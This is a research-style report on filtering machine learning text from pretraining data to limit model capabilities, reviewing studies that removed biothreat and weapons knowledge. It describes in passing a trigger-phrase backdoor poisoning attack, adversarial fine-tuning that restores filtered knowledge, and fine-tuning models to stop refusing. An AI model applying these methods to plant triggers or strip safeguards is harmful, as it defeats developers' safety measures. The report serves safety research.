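Forks and duplicates greatly increase the number of files to search. *Cracks in The Stack* (2025) reports that the full version of The Stack v2 has more than 3 billion files, several times as many as the versions without duplicates. Lozhkov and colleagues found that 78% of their cleaned Kaggle notebooks were close copies of others.

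To find near-duplicates, they split each file into overlapping runs of five words or symbols and estimated the Jaccard similarity of each pair:

similarity = runs that appear in both files ÷ different runs that appear in either file

They treated files with a similarity of at least 0.7 as duplicates and kept one from each group. Suppose two files have 1,000 different runs each and share 800 of them. Together they have 1,200 different runs, so their similarity is 800 ÷ 1,200, or 0.67, and both stay in the collection. A student who changes a modest part of a training script can therefore create a file that this method keeps as a separate document.

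The developer should classify files before removing duplicates, or at least record every repository where each file appeared. When Lozhkov and colleagues had to choose between copies, they preferred the one from the repository with more stars and forks. For a machine learning script, that repository could be a popular general project that happens to include it. If the developer removes duplicates first and keeps only that copy, removing machine learning repositories afterwards will miss the script, although the filter would have caught it in its original repository.

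### A procedure for filtering code

This procedure combines the signals above. As with the web text pipeline, the numbers are starting points that a developer would need to test.

1. Collect whole repositories, including their tags, dependency files and READMEs. Record which repositories contain each file before removing any duplicates.
2. Have people label a random sample of repositories file by file, in the same way as the audit set for web pages, with extra samples of notebooks, C++ and CUDA code, configuration files and software that calls a model.
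3. Make three lists of libraries. The first contains specialised ones such as PyTorch, TensorFlow, JAX (another Google library for neural networks), scikit-learn and Transformers. The second contains general ones such as NumPy and pandas, which count as weak evidence. The third contains SDKs that only call a model, which should not count as evidence by themselves. Update all three for every new crawl.
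4. Extract the import statements with a program that understands each language's grammar, so that comments and examples inside quotation marks don't count. Convert notebooks to plain code and text first, and match different names for the same library, such as "scikit-learn" and "sklearn".
5. Combine the tags, dependencies, imports, README score and file names into one score for each repository. A simple statistical model can learn from the labelled sample how much weight each signal deserves. Set the threshold low enough to keep at least 95% of the machine learning repositories for closer inspection.
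6. Look for specialised code that the first test may have missed. Search the remaining repositories for copied libraries, GPU functions with telltale names and files that closely resemble known machine learning code.
7. Run a learned code classifier on every file in the repositories that either search found. Give it the file's path and part of the README as well as the code, and train it on some examples with the import lines deleted. Send close calls to a large language model.
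8. Remove a repository whole if machine learning files make up more than about 80% of its text. Otherwise, remove only the machine learning files and any folders made up almost entirely of them.
9. Apply each decision to exact copies of the same file in other repositories, and check near-copies again. Then remove the remaining duplicates.
10. Filter the text around the code. Remove bug reports and pull requests that belong to machine learning repositories, and use the web classifier on manuals, tutorials and Stack Overflow answers.
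11. Measure precision and recall separately for each language and type of file, weighting files by their length in tokens. Have people label a fresh sample of what the filter kept, with extra attention to C++, CUDA and configuration files.

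## What a filter's errors mean for a whole corpus

A filter's effect on a whole corpus depends on its recall, its false-positive rate, and how common machine learning text is in that corpus.

### From error rates to tokens

Let p be the prevalence of machine learning text, r the filter's recall and f its false-positive rate, all measured in tokens. As in the earlier formula for the flagged share, the filter removes the machine learning text it catches, pr, and the harmless text it flags by mistake, (1 − p)f:

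share removed = pr + (1 − p)f

precision = pr ÷ (pr + (1 − p)f)

The machine learning text that the filter misses is p(1 − r) of the original corpus. Its share of the remaining text is slightly higher, because the corpus has shrunk:

target share left behind = p(1 − r) ÷ (1 − share removed)

The table applies these formulas to a corpus of 10 trillion tokens and a filter with 95% recall. All the rates are assumptions.

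| Prevalence | False-positive rate | Share of corpus removed | Precision | Harmless text removed | Machine learning text left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1% | 2.9% | 66% | 98 billion tokens | 10 billion tokens |
| 2% | 5% | 6.8% | 28% | 490 billion tokens | 10 billion tokens |
| 0.3% | 1% | 1.3% | 22% | 100 billion tokens | 1.5 billion tokens |

In the first row, the corpus contains 200 billion tokens of machine learning text, and the filter removes 190 billion of them. It also removes 1% of the 9.8 trillion harmless tokens. Machine learning text falls from 2% of the corpus to about 0.1%.

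A prevalence of 2% is probably too high for ordinary web text, where the estimate was 0.05% to 0.5%, but it might suit a corpus with a lot of code. The third row is more typical of the web, and there the filter removes about 3.5 harmless tokens for every token of machine learning text, even though its error rates are the same as in the first row.

The false-positive rate doesn't affect how much machine learning text gets through. Raising recall from 95% to 99% in the first row would cut the amount left from 10 billion tokens to 2 billion.

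### Why a published precision does not transfer

Because precision depends on prevalence, a developer who wants to predict a classifier's precision on another corpus first has to work out its false-positive rate:

f = pr × (1 − precision) ÷ (precision × (1 − p))

Dunham and colleagues reported 83% precision and 85% recall for their classifier of AI papers. If 20% of the test papers were about AI, the classifier's false-positive rate would be about 4.4%. At that rate, its precision would fall to about 16% on a corpus where only 1% of documents were about AI.

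The assumed 20% is too high, since only about 10% of the arXiv papers were about AI. With 10%, the false-positive rate is 1.9%, and precision would be 31% on the corpus with 1% prevalence and 8% at 0.2% prevalence. A published precision is therefore of little use without the prevalence in the test set.

The false-positive rate doesn't transfer perfectly either, because corpora contain different mixes of harmless text.

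### Errors cluster in neighbouring fields

Dunham and colleagues also ran a separate classifier for machine learning papers on Web of Science papers. It flagged 30% of papers in mathematical and computational biology, 24% in computer science and 18% in imaging science, but about 1% in physics and almost none in microbiology. Many of the flagged papers may have been about machine learning, and there were no labels to check them against. But the classifier could have made many false positives only in fields where it flagged many papers.

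Dunham and colleagues counted six arXiv categories as AI. Of the arXiv papers whose primary category was neural and evolutionary computing, 39% were also in at least one of those six, as were 42% of those whose primary category was information retrieval. A classifier trained on such inconsistent labels will probably make many of its mistakes in these fields.

A low overall error rate can hide large losses in particular subjects. Suppose 200 billion of the harmless tokens in the first row are about subjects close to machine learning, such as statistics and optimisation, and the filter wrongly removes 30% of them but only 0.4% of other harmless text. It would remove 60 billion tokens from those subjects and 38 billion from everything else, and the overall false-positive rate would still be 1%.

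A filter's misses can also be concentrated in one kind of text. Suppose that forum answers, configuration files and similar practical fragments make up 20 billion of the 200 billion machine learning tokens, and that the filter catches 60% of them and 99% of the rest. Overall recall would still be 95%, but about four-fifths of the machine learning text it missed would be practical material, which may be the most important kind to remove.

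Rathi and Radford tested the effect of errors by flipping some of their medical filter's labels at random before training models with up to 521 million parameters. A small increase in errors made a fairly accurate filter much less effective, and further errors did less additional harm. Because random flips spread errors across all subjects, the experiment does not show the effect of errors concentrated in particular subjects.

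### Choosing a threshold

To choose a threshold, a developer has to decide how much worse it is to miss a token of machine learning text than to remove a harmless one.

The table compares three thresholds on the 10-trillion-token corpus with 2% prevalence. The error rates are again assumptions. Each wrongly removed token carries a penalty of 1, and the last three columns give the total penalty, in billions, if each missed token carries a penalty of 1, 10 or 100.

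| Threshold | Recall | False-positive rate | Tokens missed | Tokens wrongly removed | Cost if a miss costs 1 | Cost if 10 | Cost if 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 80% | 0.1% | 40 billion | 10 billion | 50 | 410 | 4,010 |
| Middle | 95% | 1% | 10 billion | 98 billion | 108 | 198 | 1,098 |
| Low | 99% | 5% | 2 billion | 490 billion | 492 | 510 | 690 |

The high threshold is best if missing a token of machine learning text is as bad as removing a harmless one, the middle threshold if a miss is 10 times as bad, and the low threshold if it is 100 times as bad. Moving from the middle threshold to the low one catches another 8 billion tokens of machine learning text but removes another 392 billion harmless tokens, or 49 for each one caught. The best threshold also depends on how much of the corpus is machine learning text. At 0.3%, the high threshold would be best even if a miss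 were 10 times as bad.

The same reasoning gives a rule for single documents. If a document has probability q of being about machine learning, keeping it has an expected cost of q × (cost of a miss), and removing it has an expected cost of (1 − q) × (cost of a wrongful removal). Removing it is better when

q > cost of a wrongful removal ÷ (cost of a wrongful removal + cost of a miss)

If a miss is 10 times as bad, the developer should remove every document with a probability above about 9%.

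The rule works only if the classifier's probabilities are right for the corpus. Many classifiers learn from a training set in which half the examples belong to the target category. If such a classifier gives a document a 90% probability, the odds are 9 to 1. If machine learning documents make up 1% of the corpus, the developer has to multiply those odds by 1/99. The probability is then about 8%, so the developer would keep the document.

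For their main experiments, Rathi and Radford chose the threshold with the best F1 score. They also tried removing from 3% to 50% of all tokens. With more aggressive filters, larger models came closer to losing medical knowledge while keeping other knowledge, but they also became worse at everything. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that the biology classifier in *Deep Ignorance* also favours recall, with 44% precision at 98% recall.

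Studies of quality filters, which remove badly written or uninformative pages, give some idea of how much wrongly removed text would have helped a model. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) compared models trained on the top 3%, 10%, 30% and 100% of a web collection. The strictest filter gave the best results on small computing budgets, but lighter filters did better as budgets grew. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026), training on the unfiltered collection gave better results than training on any filtered version, provided that the model was large enough and trained for long enough.

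Large models therefore seem to learn more from mediocre text, so losing it by mistake probably hurts them more. But those quality filters discarded half or more of the text, while a machine learning filter might remove 1% to 7%. The loss of general ability should be small unless the mistakes are concentrated in a few subjects.

### Replacing the removed text

Developers usually decide in advance how long to train a model, so they replace the removed text with other text. Otherwise, the filtered model would train on fewer tokens than an unfiltered one, and a comparison of the two would mix the effects of missing knowledge and less training.

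The replacement text has to pass through the same filter, which will miss some of the machine learning text in it. In the first row of the first table, refilling the corpus to 10 trillion tokens increases the remaining machine learning text from 10 billion tokens to 10.3 billion.

Replacement matters much more when the target is common. Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, removed chess games containing a check and drew replacements from the same supply. About 94% of the games contained one, so most replacements did too. Their formula for how common positions in check would be, relative to the unfiltered games, is equivalent to

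remaining share = (1 − r) ÷ (1 − 0.942r)

A filter that caught 90% of the games with a check would therefore leave positions with a check 66% as common as before. Machine learning is far too rare in web text for this to happen there, but the effect would be noticeable in a midtraining mix with many research papers.

Replacement can also improve a model's knowledge of unrelated subjects. Shilov and colleagues trained 254-million-parameter models on Wikipedia, keeping the number of training steps fixed. A weak filter removed only articles labelled as biology, while a strict one also removed medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment. For each subject, they then calculated how much compute an unfiltered model would need to match the filtered models, relative to its full training run.

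| Subject | Weak filter | Strict filter |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | 95% less | 96% less |
| Medicine, chemistry, earth and environment | 7% less | 67% less |
| Culture, geography and history | 10% more | 15% more |

The strict filter barely reduced the models' knowledge of biology any further, but it badly damaged their knowledge of neighbouring sciences. The models were very small, and the test measured how well they predict text, not how well they answer questions. Still, the result is a reason not to widen a machine learning filter to all of statistics to catch a few more documents.

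### How much surviving text is enough

In the first example, a filter with 95% recall misses 10 billion tokens, more than the estimated total for all the machine learning papers posted on arXiv through 2025. On a corpus twice as large, the same filter would miss twice as much. This matters if a model's learning depends on how much text it reads about a subject, and less if it depends on that text's share of the corpus.

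The best evidence that the absolute amount matters comes from research on data poisoning. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) added documents to the training data in which a trigger phrase was followed by gibberish. With 250 such documents, about 420,000 tokens, every model from 600 million to 13 billion parameters learned to produce gibberish after the phrase. With 100 documents, the attack failed. The 250 documents worked about equally well at every model size, although they made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest model's.

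If learning about a subject works the same way, a larger corpus needs a more accurate filter, as Shilov and colleagues argue. The recall required to leave at most A tokens is

required recall = 1 − A ÷ (p × corpus size)

Suppose, purely for illustration, that 1 billion tokens of machine learning text were too little to do harm. If 2% of a corpus's tokens were machine learning text, a filter would need 95% recall to leave only that much in a corpus of 1 trillion tokens, and 99.5% in one of 10 trillion.

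The 250 documents all taught the same simple habit, whereas machine learning involves thousands of facts and skills, so the result doesn't show that 250 documents could teach machine learning to a model. The trigger phrase was also unusual, so ordinary text probably did little to interfere with what the model learned about it.

Interference seems to be a large part of why model size matters. In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) trained models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters on ordinary text mixed with examples of two artificial tasks, comparing tokens according to a hidden order and a form of addition. The frequency of the examples ranged from about 1,000 per batch to one every ten batches. Only the larger models learned the tasks when examples were rare. In a small model, training on ordinary text overwrote what the model had learned from one rare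 example before the next one arrived. A larger model kept more of it and could build on it.

Larger models also memorise more from each example. *Octen-WebGR* (2026) trained models of different sizes to find the right web page for a search query, using each example the same number of times for every model. A model with 4 billion parameters was as accurate on 32 million pages as one with 1.7 billion was on 8 million. This was a test of memory, so it is weaker evidence about skills such as running experiments.

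In the experiment most like a topic filter, Marosi and Antal reduced text about Rust, a programming language, to 3% of its usual share. Their 7-billion-parameter model was trained on only about 259,000 tokens of identifiable Rust. It predicted Rust terms correctly 52% of the time and 18% of its programs compiled, compared with 76% and 45% for a model trained on unfiltered data. The filter clearly worked, but the model still learned some Rust, probably with help from text about other languages. The whole training run was about 3.9 billion tokens, so a filter that left 3% of the Rust in a 10-trillion-token corpus would leave roughly 2,500 times as much Rust.

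In further experiments on chess, Marosi and Antal trained models on only a share s of the replies to check. They found that the effect was close to that of an effective share:

effective share = (s + t) ÷ (1 + t)

Here t is how much the rest of the training data teaches the skill, relative to the skill's own examples. As the models improved, t fell from about 0.15 to 0.015. Reducing s from 5% to 1% would therefore lower the effective share by a fifth early in training, from 17% to 14%, but by more than half later, from 6.4% to 2.5%. If the same is true of machine learning, improving a filter's recall makes more difference in a stronger model. The formula also worked well for a 7-billion-parameter model's knowledge of capital cities, but was less accurate for several other skills.

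A little concentrated text can have a large effect after pretraining. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, removed the 20% of a corpus that a classifier ranked as most medical, trained a model on the rest, and then fine-tuned it on medical papers. A model with about 1 billion parameters needed only 100,000 tokens, about the length of six arXiv papers, to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model. Part of this improvement may have come from learning the style of medical papers, and a model would probably learn less from the same amount of text scattered through a corpus.

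Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective as models grew to 1.8 billion parameters, even though their filters missed some medical text. They caution that much larger models might still learn dangerous abilities from the few examples that get through.

Nobody has measured how much text it takes to teach a model to do machine learning research. But 10 billion tokens would probably teach a large model at least the basics, since it is far more than the filters in these experiments left behind. Preventing that might require recall well above 99%. Zhou and colleagues' BERT classifier came close to that recall on computer science papers, but only by wrongly flagging most of the other papers too.

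## The 2025 experiments that removed biological and weapons knowledge

Two studies published in August 2025 come closest to testing the proposal. In each, researchers removed a dangerous subject from a pretraining corpus, trained language models on the rest, and tested what the models had failed to learn. *Deep Ignorance* removed text on biology that could help someone make a biological weapon. A study at Anthropic removed text on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Neither study removed machine learning content, so how well their results apply to the proposal depends on how similar machine learning text is to the text they removed.

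### How *Deep Ignorance* filtered its data

Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and eight colleagues at EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford wanted a way to protect open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. A developer cannot take back such a model after releasing it.

The researchers tried to remove what they call biothreat proxy knowledge, which is knowledge of subjects such as virology and genetic engineering that is fairly harmless in itself but that a person would probably need to make a biological weapon. A public test called WMDP-Bio measures this knowledge with 1,273 multiple-choice questions. Its makers also share 24,453 scientific papers that contain the knowledge, and 66,360 papers on general biology for comparison.

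The filter began with a blocklist. The researchers had Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, extract specialist terms from 15,231 of the biothreat papers, and set aside other papers for tuning and testing. In a second pass, Llama removed terms that had little to do with biological risk. The researchers also removed terms that were too common in general biology, keeping only those with at least 40% of their occurrences in biothreat papers. This left 6,178 terms. Some are clearly relevant, such as "filoviruses", but the list also includes terms like "bioinformatics" that appear in a lot of harmless text.

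The blocklist flagged the 8.42% of the 410 million pretraining documents that contained at least two of these terms. It cleared the other 91.58% with very little computing power, because it only had to search for words.

ModernBERT, one of the small encoders described earlier, could then check the flagged documents. Most of the expert-labelled examples were scientific papers, and a classifier trained only on papers might not recognise the same facts in a lecture or an exam. The researchers therefore had a Llama model rewrite papers in those forms, and had Llama 3.3 70B label about 75,000 web pages. The classifier gave each part of a document a score between 0 and 1, and the researchers removed the whole document if any part scored above 0.0105.

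The two main versions of the filter, strong and weak, differed only in midtraining. In pretraining, both used only the blocklist and removed 8.42% of documents. In midtraining, the strong filter again used only the blocklist and removed 9.36% of documents. The weak filter removed a document flagged by the blocklist only if ModernBERT also flagged it, and removed 4.96%.

Every model had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens, 50 billion of them in midtraining. To reach that total, the filtered models trained on some of the remaining text twice. In midtraining, the weak filter also replaced the removed documents with others that the blocklist had flagged but ModernBERT had cleared, to keep the amount of science in the mix about the same. A developer filtering out machine learning could similarly add statistics notes and applied papers that the filter had cleared.

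Running both stages on all the data took about a day and a half on 80 H100s. Filtering and its preparation added 0.83% to the computing needed to train one model. About half of this was for rewriting papers with Llama, which a developer would need to do only once. The computing needed to run the classifier depends on the size of the corpus, not the model, so it would be a smaller share of the total for a much larger model.

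### Where the 44% precision comes from

Shilov and colleagues report 44% precision and 98% recall for the biology classifier, but Appendix D.1 of *Deep Ignorance* shows that these figures describe the blocklist alone, without ModernBERT. They were measured on a set of labelled test documents, not on the training corpus.

The appendix gives results for two versions of the test set:

| Test set | Harmless documents | Precision | Recall |
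|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific papers and rewritten papers | 12,884 | 58% | 98% |
| The same, plus web pages labelled by Llama | 19,521 | 44% | 98% |

The web pages made the blocklist look worse because the researchers had chosen them from pages it had already flagged. All 6,637 harmless pages were therefore false positives, and they account for about half of those in the larger set. The selection also guaranteed that the blocklist would catch every harmful web page in the test. Its 98% recall is good evidence that it recognises scientific papers on the subject, but does not measure how many harmful web pages it would miss because they use none of its terms.

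The blocklist's precision would be different on a real corpus. About 36% of the larger test set was biothreat text, so the formula from the previous section gives a false-positive rate of 69%. In the pretraining data, the blocklist flagged only 8.42% of documents, so its false-positive rate there can't have been much above 8%. But its precision was probably far lower too, because biothreat text is rare. If 0.5% of the documents were biothreat text and the blocklist caught 98% of them, its precision would have been 0.49 ÷ 8.42, or about 6%.

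EleutherAI did not measure precision or recall on the actual corpus, because labelling enough documents would have been too much work. The researchers looked at a few random documents that the weak filter had removed from the midtraining data. These included a news story about oil prices during the pandemic, an article on a college basketball tournament that ended early in March 2020, and a programmer's question about protecting C# code from reverse engineering. The researchers concluded that their filters probably had high false-positive rates, and expected that better filters could remove much less.

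### What the filtered models knew

A model can easily beat random guessing on WMDP-Bio without knowing the material. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. The researchers showed three other language models the answer choices without the questions, and all three chose correctly on 405 questions. They removed those questions and used the remaining 868 as their multiple-choice test.

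They also used a harder version, called a cloze test, that doesn't show the model the possible answers together. They measured the probability the model assigned to each answer as a continuation of the question, and counted the most likely answer as its choice. Random guessing would score 25% on average on both versions.

| Test | No filter | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biothreat, multiple choice | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
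| Biothreat, cloze | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| MMLU (academic and professional subjects) | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |
| PIQA (everyday physical common sense) | 76.4% | 75.7% | 76.9% |
| LAMBADA (the last word of a passage) | 47.1% | 47.3% | 54.1% |
| HellaSwag (how an everyday scene continues) | 55.8% | 55.9% | 55.8% |

The filtered models did about as well as random guessing on the cloze test, but better on the multiple-choice test. This is perhaps because a model can still guess the answers to some of the remaining multiple-choice questions from general knowledge or by comparing the options.

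A filtered model might also have scored badly because the filter had removed exam questions along with the biology, leaving the model less familiar with the format. To check this, the researchers trained an unfiltered model and one with the weak filter on about 99,000 multiple-choice documents from other subjects. Both models' biothreat scores rose by about two percentage points, so the gap stayed the same.

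The filters did little damage to general ability. The strong filter lowered the MMLU score by 1.7 points, and the weak filter barely lowered it. The weak filter's seven-point gain on LAMBADA is harder to explain. Each column describes a single model, so some of these differences may be luck. EleutherAI says in its summary of the study that the results made it more worried about removing too little than too much. This is encouraging for a machine learning filter, since these models lost more than 8% of their pretraining documents, most of them probably harmless, and remained about as capable on these tests. However, the tests are broad and would not show whether a model had become worse at a specific field such as vaccine research.

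### Putting the knowledge back

EleutherAI then tried to undo the filtering with adversarial fine-tuning on the papers the test questions came from. The attack ran for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, which took about 17 hours on two H200 chips, a newer data-centre model. The filtered models' scores rose but stayed noticeably below the unfiltered model's.

The researchers compared this with circuit breaking, a method applied after pretraining that scrambles a model's internal activity when it processes a dangerous subject. Before any attack, circuit breaking worked about as well as filtering. After a little fine-tuning on the biothreat papers, the circuit-broken model returned to the unfiltered level. Even fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles undid circuit breaking, but it did not change the filtered models' biothreat scores.

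EleutherAI calls the filtered models resistant to tampering but not robust, because it expects that enough good data would eventually restore the knowledge. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that the computing needed to reverse the filter would cost less than $100. Their estimate assumes that training on 305 million tokens is enough to recover the lost performance, but the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* had not fully recovered by the end of the attack. Even if full recovery took ten times as much training, it would cost less than $1,000.

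Good data for restoring filtered knowledge may be harder to get than computing time. Making the WMDP papers and tests cost more than $200,000, and EleutherAI notes that truly dangerous material would probably be harder to collect. This is one of the most important differences from machine learning, where anyone who wanted to restore a model's knowledge could download hundreds of thousands of papers from arXiv and millions of code files from GitHub for free.

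Other experiments suggest that a filter can be much less durable than the one in *Deep Ignorance*:

| Experiment | Subject removed | Model size | Fine-tuning needed to match an unfiltered model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glarou and Jaggi | Medicine | 1 billion parameters | 0.1 million tokens |
| Shilov and colleagues, weak filter | Biology | 254 million parameters | 85 million tokens |
| EleutherAI | Biothreat knowledge | 6.9 billion parameters | More than 305 million tokens |

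The first two experiments measured how well a model predicts text on the subject, an ability that may recover sooner than the ability to answer questions about it. Both used this measure, so it can't explain why their results differ by a factor of 850. Part of the reason may be that Glarou and Jaggi looked for the fine-tuning settings that restored the knowledge fastest, as a determined attacker would.

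Glarou and Jaggi also strengthened a filter. After every 50 ordinary pretraining steps, they added one that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed medical documents. Their largest model then needed 2.1 million tokens to catch up, about 20 times as many as with filtering alone, and it was hardly any worse at predicting other text. But 2.1 million tokens is still only about as much text as 120 arXiv papers.

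Maiwald and colleagues showed that a filter gives little protection when the attacker has the missing data. They trained models to predict protein sequences instead of words, and left viral proteins out of the training data. The filtered models were worse than unfiltered ones at predicting viral proteins, but about as good on others. Fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored the lost ability. The cost rose with model size, but was only about $80 for the largest model, which had 3 billion parameters.

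Adding false information to the training data does not seem to help. Millidge had suggested training models on subtly wrong alignment texts if filtering proved too costly, and EleutherAI tried something similar in biology. The researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the biothreat papers with incorrect facts, then mixed the results into a filtered model's midtraining data. This brought no convincing improvement over filtering alone, and the model's biothreat scores rose on several tests. The researchers suspect that even false biology made the model more familiar with the subject's ideas and so better at guessing. False machine learning papers might cause the same problem.

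### Supplying the information in the prompt

Filtering did little to stop a model from using information in its prompt. EleutherAI had Claude write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biothreat papers. The filtered models scored close to chance without the abstracts, but did nearly as well as the unfiltered model when the prompt included the relevant one.

This matters because many AI systems can now search the web. But the questions were meant to be trivial for a non-expert who had the abstract, so they mainly tested reading. Making a new training method work is much harder than finding a fact in a paper about it, and the experiment does not show that a filtered model could make one work.

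Adding circuit breaking helped because it made models answer poorly even when given the abstract. An attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract could still defeat every combination of defences.

The same weakness could be useful to a company that keeps its weights private. EleutherAI suggests that such a company could store the filtered-out material in a database and let the model consult it only when working for trusted users. The company could give its own safety researchers a filtered model and a library of machine learning papers, although this model would probably be less useful to them than one that had learned the field in training.

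### Anthropic's weapons filter

In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) paid more attention to the choice of classifier, comparing six ways of finding text that could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. These included fastText, a list of dangerous names, a small language model fine-tuned on labelled examples, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written rules in its prompt.

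A less familiar method compared the predictions of two language models, an ordinary one and one trained on a lot of weapons text. If the second model predicted a document much better than the ordinary one did, the document was probably about weapons. A developer could identify machine learning documents the same way, using a model fine-tuned on machine learning papers.

The researchers had no labelled documents for testing the classifiers, so they had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write some. They used its answers to ordinary chemistry and biology questions as harmless examples. For harmful examples, they used answers from a version of the model without refusals to questions from WMDP, the family of tests that includes WMDP-Bio. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written rules was the best classifier, with an F1 score of 0.96, and the small fine-tuned model came second with 0.94. Running Claude on the whole corpus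 would have been too expensive, so the researchers used the small model.

They then trained pairs of language models from scratch, one on unfiltered data and one on filtered data, with the same number of documents for each. They describe the models only as medium-sized. On multiple-choice questions from WMDP, accuracy fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. That is a drop of 2.9 percentage points, or about 9% of the original score. Chen and colleagues call it a 33% reduction because they count only the part of the score that is better than guessing:

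share of ability kept = (30.8 − 25) ÷ (33.7 − 25) = 5.8 ÷ 8.7 ≈ 0.67

Measuring the reduction from 25% is reasonable because a model that had forgotten everything would still score 25%, so measuring from zero would make even a perfect filter look weak. But dividing by a small number also makes the result less certain. Each accuracy has a margin of ±0.4 points. If that is one standard error, the true reduction could easily be anywhere from about 22% to 44%. The 33% also comes from one of several thresholds that the researchers tried, so it may slightly overstate the filter's effect.

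On the same measure, the weak filter in *Deep Ignorance* removed about 50% of the unfiltered model's ability on the multiple-choice test and 84% on the cloze test. The studies used different questions, models and corpora, so this doesn't show that EleutherAI had the better filter. Its filter may just have removed more text.

At the chosen threshold, Anthropic's filter caused no significant loss in general knowledge, chemistry and biology, mathematics, code or prose. The mathematics results were noisy, with gains at some thresholds and losses at others. Overly aggressive filtering reduced performance most in chemistry and biology. A machine learning filter would presumably put statistics and programming most at risk.

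### Why the better classifier made the filter worse

Chen and colleagues also tried a two-step filter that combined the small model with the best classifier, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The model trained on the filtered data had slightly more knowledge of weapons than the one trained on unfiltered data, even though the combined filter should have been at least as good as the small model alone.

The most likely explanation is that the classifier test was too easy. Claude had written all of the test documents as neat answers to exam questions that were either clearly dangerous or clearly harmless. Real web pages are longer, messier and more ambiguous, so a high score on the test was a poor predictor of performance on them. The researchers also suggest that harm is hard to define in a prompt, and that a fine-tuned model can learn unwritten distinctions from examples.

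How the two steps were combined may also have mattered. If Claude only checked documents the small model had flagged, it could return documents to the corpus but not catch any the small model had missed. Any dangerous document it wrongly cleared would have weakened the filter. This would explain why a filter had little effect, but not why the filtered model knew more than the unfiltered one. That result was probably due to chance or to the documents that replaced the removed ones.

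A developer of a machine learning filter could make the same mistake by testing classifiers only on tutorials and recipes written by a language model. The safest way to compare filters is to train a model on each filter's output and test what it has learned, as Chen and colleagues eventually did. This takes a lot of compute, but small models may be enough to rule out the worst filters.

Chen and colleagues did not test whether fine-tuning could restore the removed knowledge. They suggest applying the method to AI research by removing papers that describe how an AI system could deceive people, sabotage work or cheat on its training objective, in the hope that models would become less able and less inclined to do these things. This is much closer to Millidge's aim than to limiting models' ability to do research, since it would leave most machine learning papers in the training data.

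### What OpenAI has reported

In the same month, OpenAI released its open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, which it had trained on filtered data. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) says the company removed harmful content, especially hazardous biology, by reusing filters it had built for GPT-4o. The card does not say how much text the filters removed or how accurate they were.

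Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) report in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that OpenAI also cut several biology-related datasets by about half. To test the effect, they trained gpt-oss-120b and o4-mini to stop refusing, then compared them on biology tests. OpenAI had not cut o4-mini's biology data in this way, and the two models have similar general ability. They did about equally well, so halving the data seems to have made little difference.

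This is a much weaker experiment than the other two, because gpt-oss-120b and o4-mini were separate products and may have differed in many other ways. It also tested only the halving of the biology text, not the filter for hazardous text. The result is unsurprising, since removing half of a subject is like using a filter with only 50% recall. Wallace and colleagues suggest the result may be reassuring, because if the missing biology text made so little difference, attackers may not gain much by adding it back.

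### How machine learning text compares

*Deep Ignorance* and Anthropic's study show that filtering training data can remove much of a model's knowledge of a narrow scientific subject with little loss of general ability. The same may not be true of machine learning, because text about it differs in relevant ways from text about biology and weapons.

| | Biothreat text | Machine learning content |
|---|---|---|
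| Share of the corpus | Probably under 1% of web documents | Roughly 0.05–0.5% of web text and 0.5–3% of public code |
| Boundary | Distinctive vocabulary, but overlaps with medicine and news about epidemics | Many ordinary words, and overlaps with statistics, programming and every science that uses it |
| Labels | 24,453 papers that experts selected | Far more papers, labelled by their authors, but few reliable labels for web pages or code |
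| Test | WMDP-Bio, which even a small model can take | Research tasks that only strong models can attempt |

**Share of the corpus.** Nobody knows what share of the corpus is biothreat text, but one version of the filter in *Deep Ignorance* gives a rough idea. With ModernBERT's threshold at 0.5 instead of 0.0105, the two stages together removed 0.94% of pretraining documents and 2.02% of midtraining documents. Machine learning content is probably about as rare on the web, so the amount of text to remove is not a serious obstacle. Code is the larger difference, because the *Deep Ignorance* models trained mostly on English web pages and the filter never had to handle whole repositories, where machine learning is more common and harder to recognise.

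A blocklist works fairly well for biothreats because virologists use words that hardly anyone else does. A page that mentions two kinds of filovirus is very likely to be about virology. Machine learning has some distinctive terms, such as "backpropagation", but much of its vocabulary is everyday words such as "model", "training", "attention" and "weights". Tice and colleagues had a similar problem with their blocklist for hostile AI, since much of what it flagged was about science, software, ecology or the military.

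Biothreat filtering has grey areas too. EleutherAI avoided defining dangerous biology by using WMDP-Bio as its target, and it acknowledges that a real developer would face many of them. In machine learning, the grey areas are larger and contain more that people want a model to know. People can usually do without a model's help with obscure viruses, but a great many use models for statistics and programming.

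**Availability of labels.** EleutherAI had a set of papers that experts had already sorted into dangerous and ordinary biology. The arXiv categories offer many more examples of machine learning papers, but they are much less consistent. A developer could instead have a large model label the documents. Rathi and Radford, whose main method removes single tokens, also used Claude Sonnet 4 to label whole medical documents, and their classifier reached an F1 score of 0.94 against Claude's labels.

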